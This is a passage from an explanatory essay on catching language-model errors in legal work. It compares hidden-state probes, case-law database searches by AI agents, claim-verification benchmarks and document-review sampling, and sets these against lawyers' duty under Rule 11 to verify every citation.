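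The probe may have learned to predict court decisions instead of recognising the model's mistakes. Santra and colleagues also tested the models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where 66% of the test cases involved a violation. Always answering "violation" would have beaten all three models, which scored between 54% and 61%. With models this weak, a probe trained on thousands of labelled cases could improve accuracy just by learning which facts tend to lead to which outcome. A classifier trained on the case text alone would test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

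Performance can also fall on new cases. Llama's probe had an AUROC of 0.95 on cases held out from the training set. On the test set, it caught 85% of the errors but also flagged about a third of the correct answers, which would fit an AUROC nearer 0.85. The two sets differed in at least one important way, since the courts had rejected 62% of the appeals in the training set but only 50% in the test set.

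Santra and colleagues didn't compare their probe with output probabilities either. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) made that comparison outside law, against a baseline that combined several output-level signals. Adding hidden states to that baseline raised AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended answers and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.

Predicting a court's decision is also very different from legal research or contract review. Neither study tested whether hidden states reveal an invented case, a misread opinion or a misunderstood contract clause.

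### What a database lookup catches

Searching a case-law database can expose an invented case without a probe, labelled examples or access to the model. This is the best argument that law needs disagreement flags less than medicine does.

Liu and colleagues tested how well AI agents can do the searching. They inserted errors into excerpts from real briefs, added model-written descriptions of cases, and gave five models access to legal and web searches. All but the smallest model found more than 80% of the invented cases and mismatched case names. With the search tools, GPT-5 found 84% of all errors, compared with 58% without them, but only 41% of its flags were right. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of its flags were right. About a quarter of the benchmark's citations contained an error, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of flags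 in ordinary filings.

A failed search doesn't prove that a case is fake. CourtListener, a free database, had no record of 132 real citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as false and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Free databases also often lack the page numbers that lawyers cite, which helps explain why GPT-5 caught only 53% of wrong page references. Commercial databases fill many of these gaps, but people who represent themselves often can't afford a subscription.

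Some of what a model invents can't be checked against a case-law database. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a case in which ChatGPT made up police testimony. Exposing that would have required the trial record.

### Real cases that don't support the claim

Looking up a case can confirm that it exists, but not that it says what the brief claims. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. The cases he cited were all real, but his correction removed the quotation marks and kept the inaccurate account of them. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

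Giving a model the full opinion reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) had seven models check 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court. On average, the models accepted 4% of the claims that the opinion contradicted and 15% of those that it neither supported nor contradicted, though Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly half of the second kind. Gemini 3 Flash did best, accepting 3.5% of both kinds combined, but it had also helped build the benchmark.

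The models sometimes relied on outside legal knowledge instead of the text of the opinion. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion mentioned only the section number of the statute, but models that could identify the offense from that number accepted the claim. A probe might make the same mistake, because the hidden states may reflect that the claim is true in general. It would need to be trained on whether the opinion supports a claim, not on whether the claim is true.

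A second model may be a more practical check. Only eight of the 3,396 claims misled all seven models, while 290 misled at least three. Disagreement between models could therefore help a lawyer find many of the misread cases that a lookup would miss.

### Sampling in document review

Lawyers already use classifiers to decide which documents a person should read. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of documents for relevant ones. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some of the documents, a classifier ranks the rest, and the lawyers read those above a cut-off. A federal magistrate judge in New York approved this approach in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012.

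To check the cut-off, the lawyers read a random sample of the documents that the classifier set aside, which they call an elusion test. Suppose the classifier sets aside 80,000 documents and the lawyers find 7,200 relevant ones among the rest. If a sample of 1,500 discarded documents contains 15 relevant ones, the estimate for all 80,000 is 800. The search has then found

7,200 / (7,200 + 800) = 90%

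of the relevant documents. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 85% to 94%.

The same kind of sample could measure how many errors a disagreement flag misses. But document review can tolerate some missed documents because it aims only for a reasonable search. Lawyers have no similar leeway for false citations in a brief, so a low average miss rate doesn't excuse them from checking each citation.

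### The duty to verify

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court filing certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. The rule makes no exception for answers that software did not flag. Demir notes that courts expect lawyers to read and verify every authority they cite, whatever its source. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

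Relying on a colleague isn't a safe defence either. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a lawyer said he had received a brief at the last minute. The judge fined two other lawyers but not him, and found that all three had violated professional rules.

Some courts and regulators want to make the duty more explicit. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. In June 2026, the Texas Supreme Court preliminarily approved a rule under which signers would represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

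A lawyer can't use a flag to decide which citations in a court filing to leave unchecked, as a clinic might with routine messages. The flag can only show which opinions to read first or most carefully. That could still help, since lawyers caught with false citations often blame a lack of time, as Liu and colleagues note. But a lawyer in a hurry may treat an unflagged citation as verified.

Many people have no lawyer to do the checking. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer. Rule 11 and similar state rules apply to them too, but a flag with the message "ask a lawyer" is little use to someone who can't afford one. A tool for the public would need to send flagged questions to a legal aid service or court help desk with enough staff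 to answer them.
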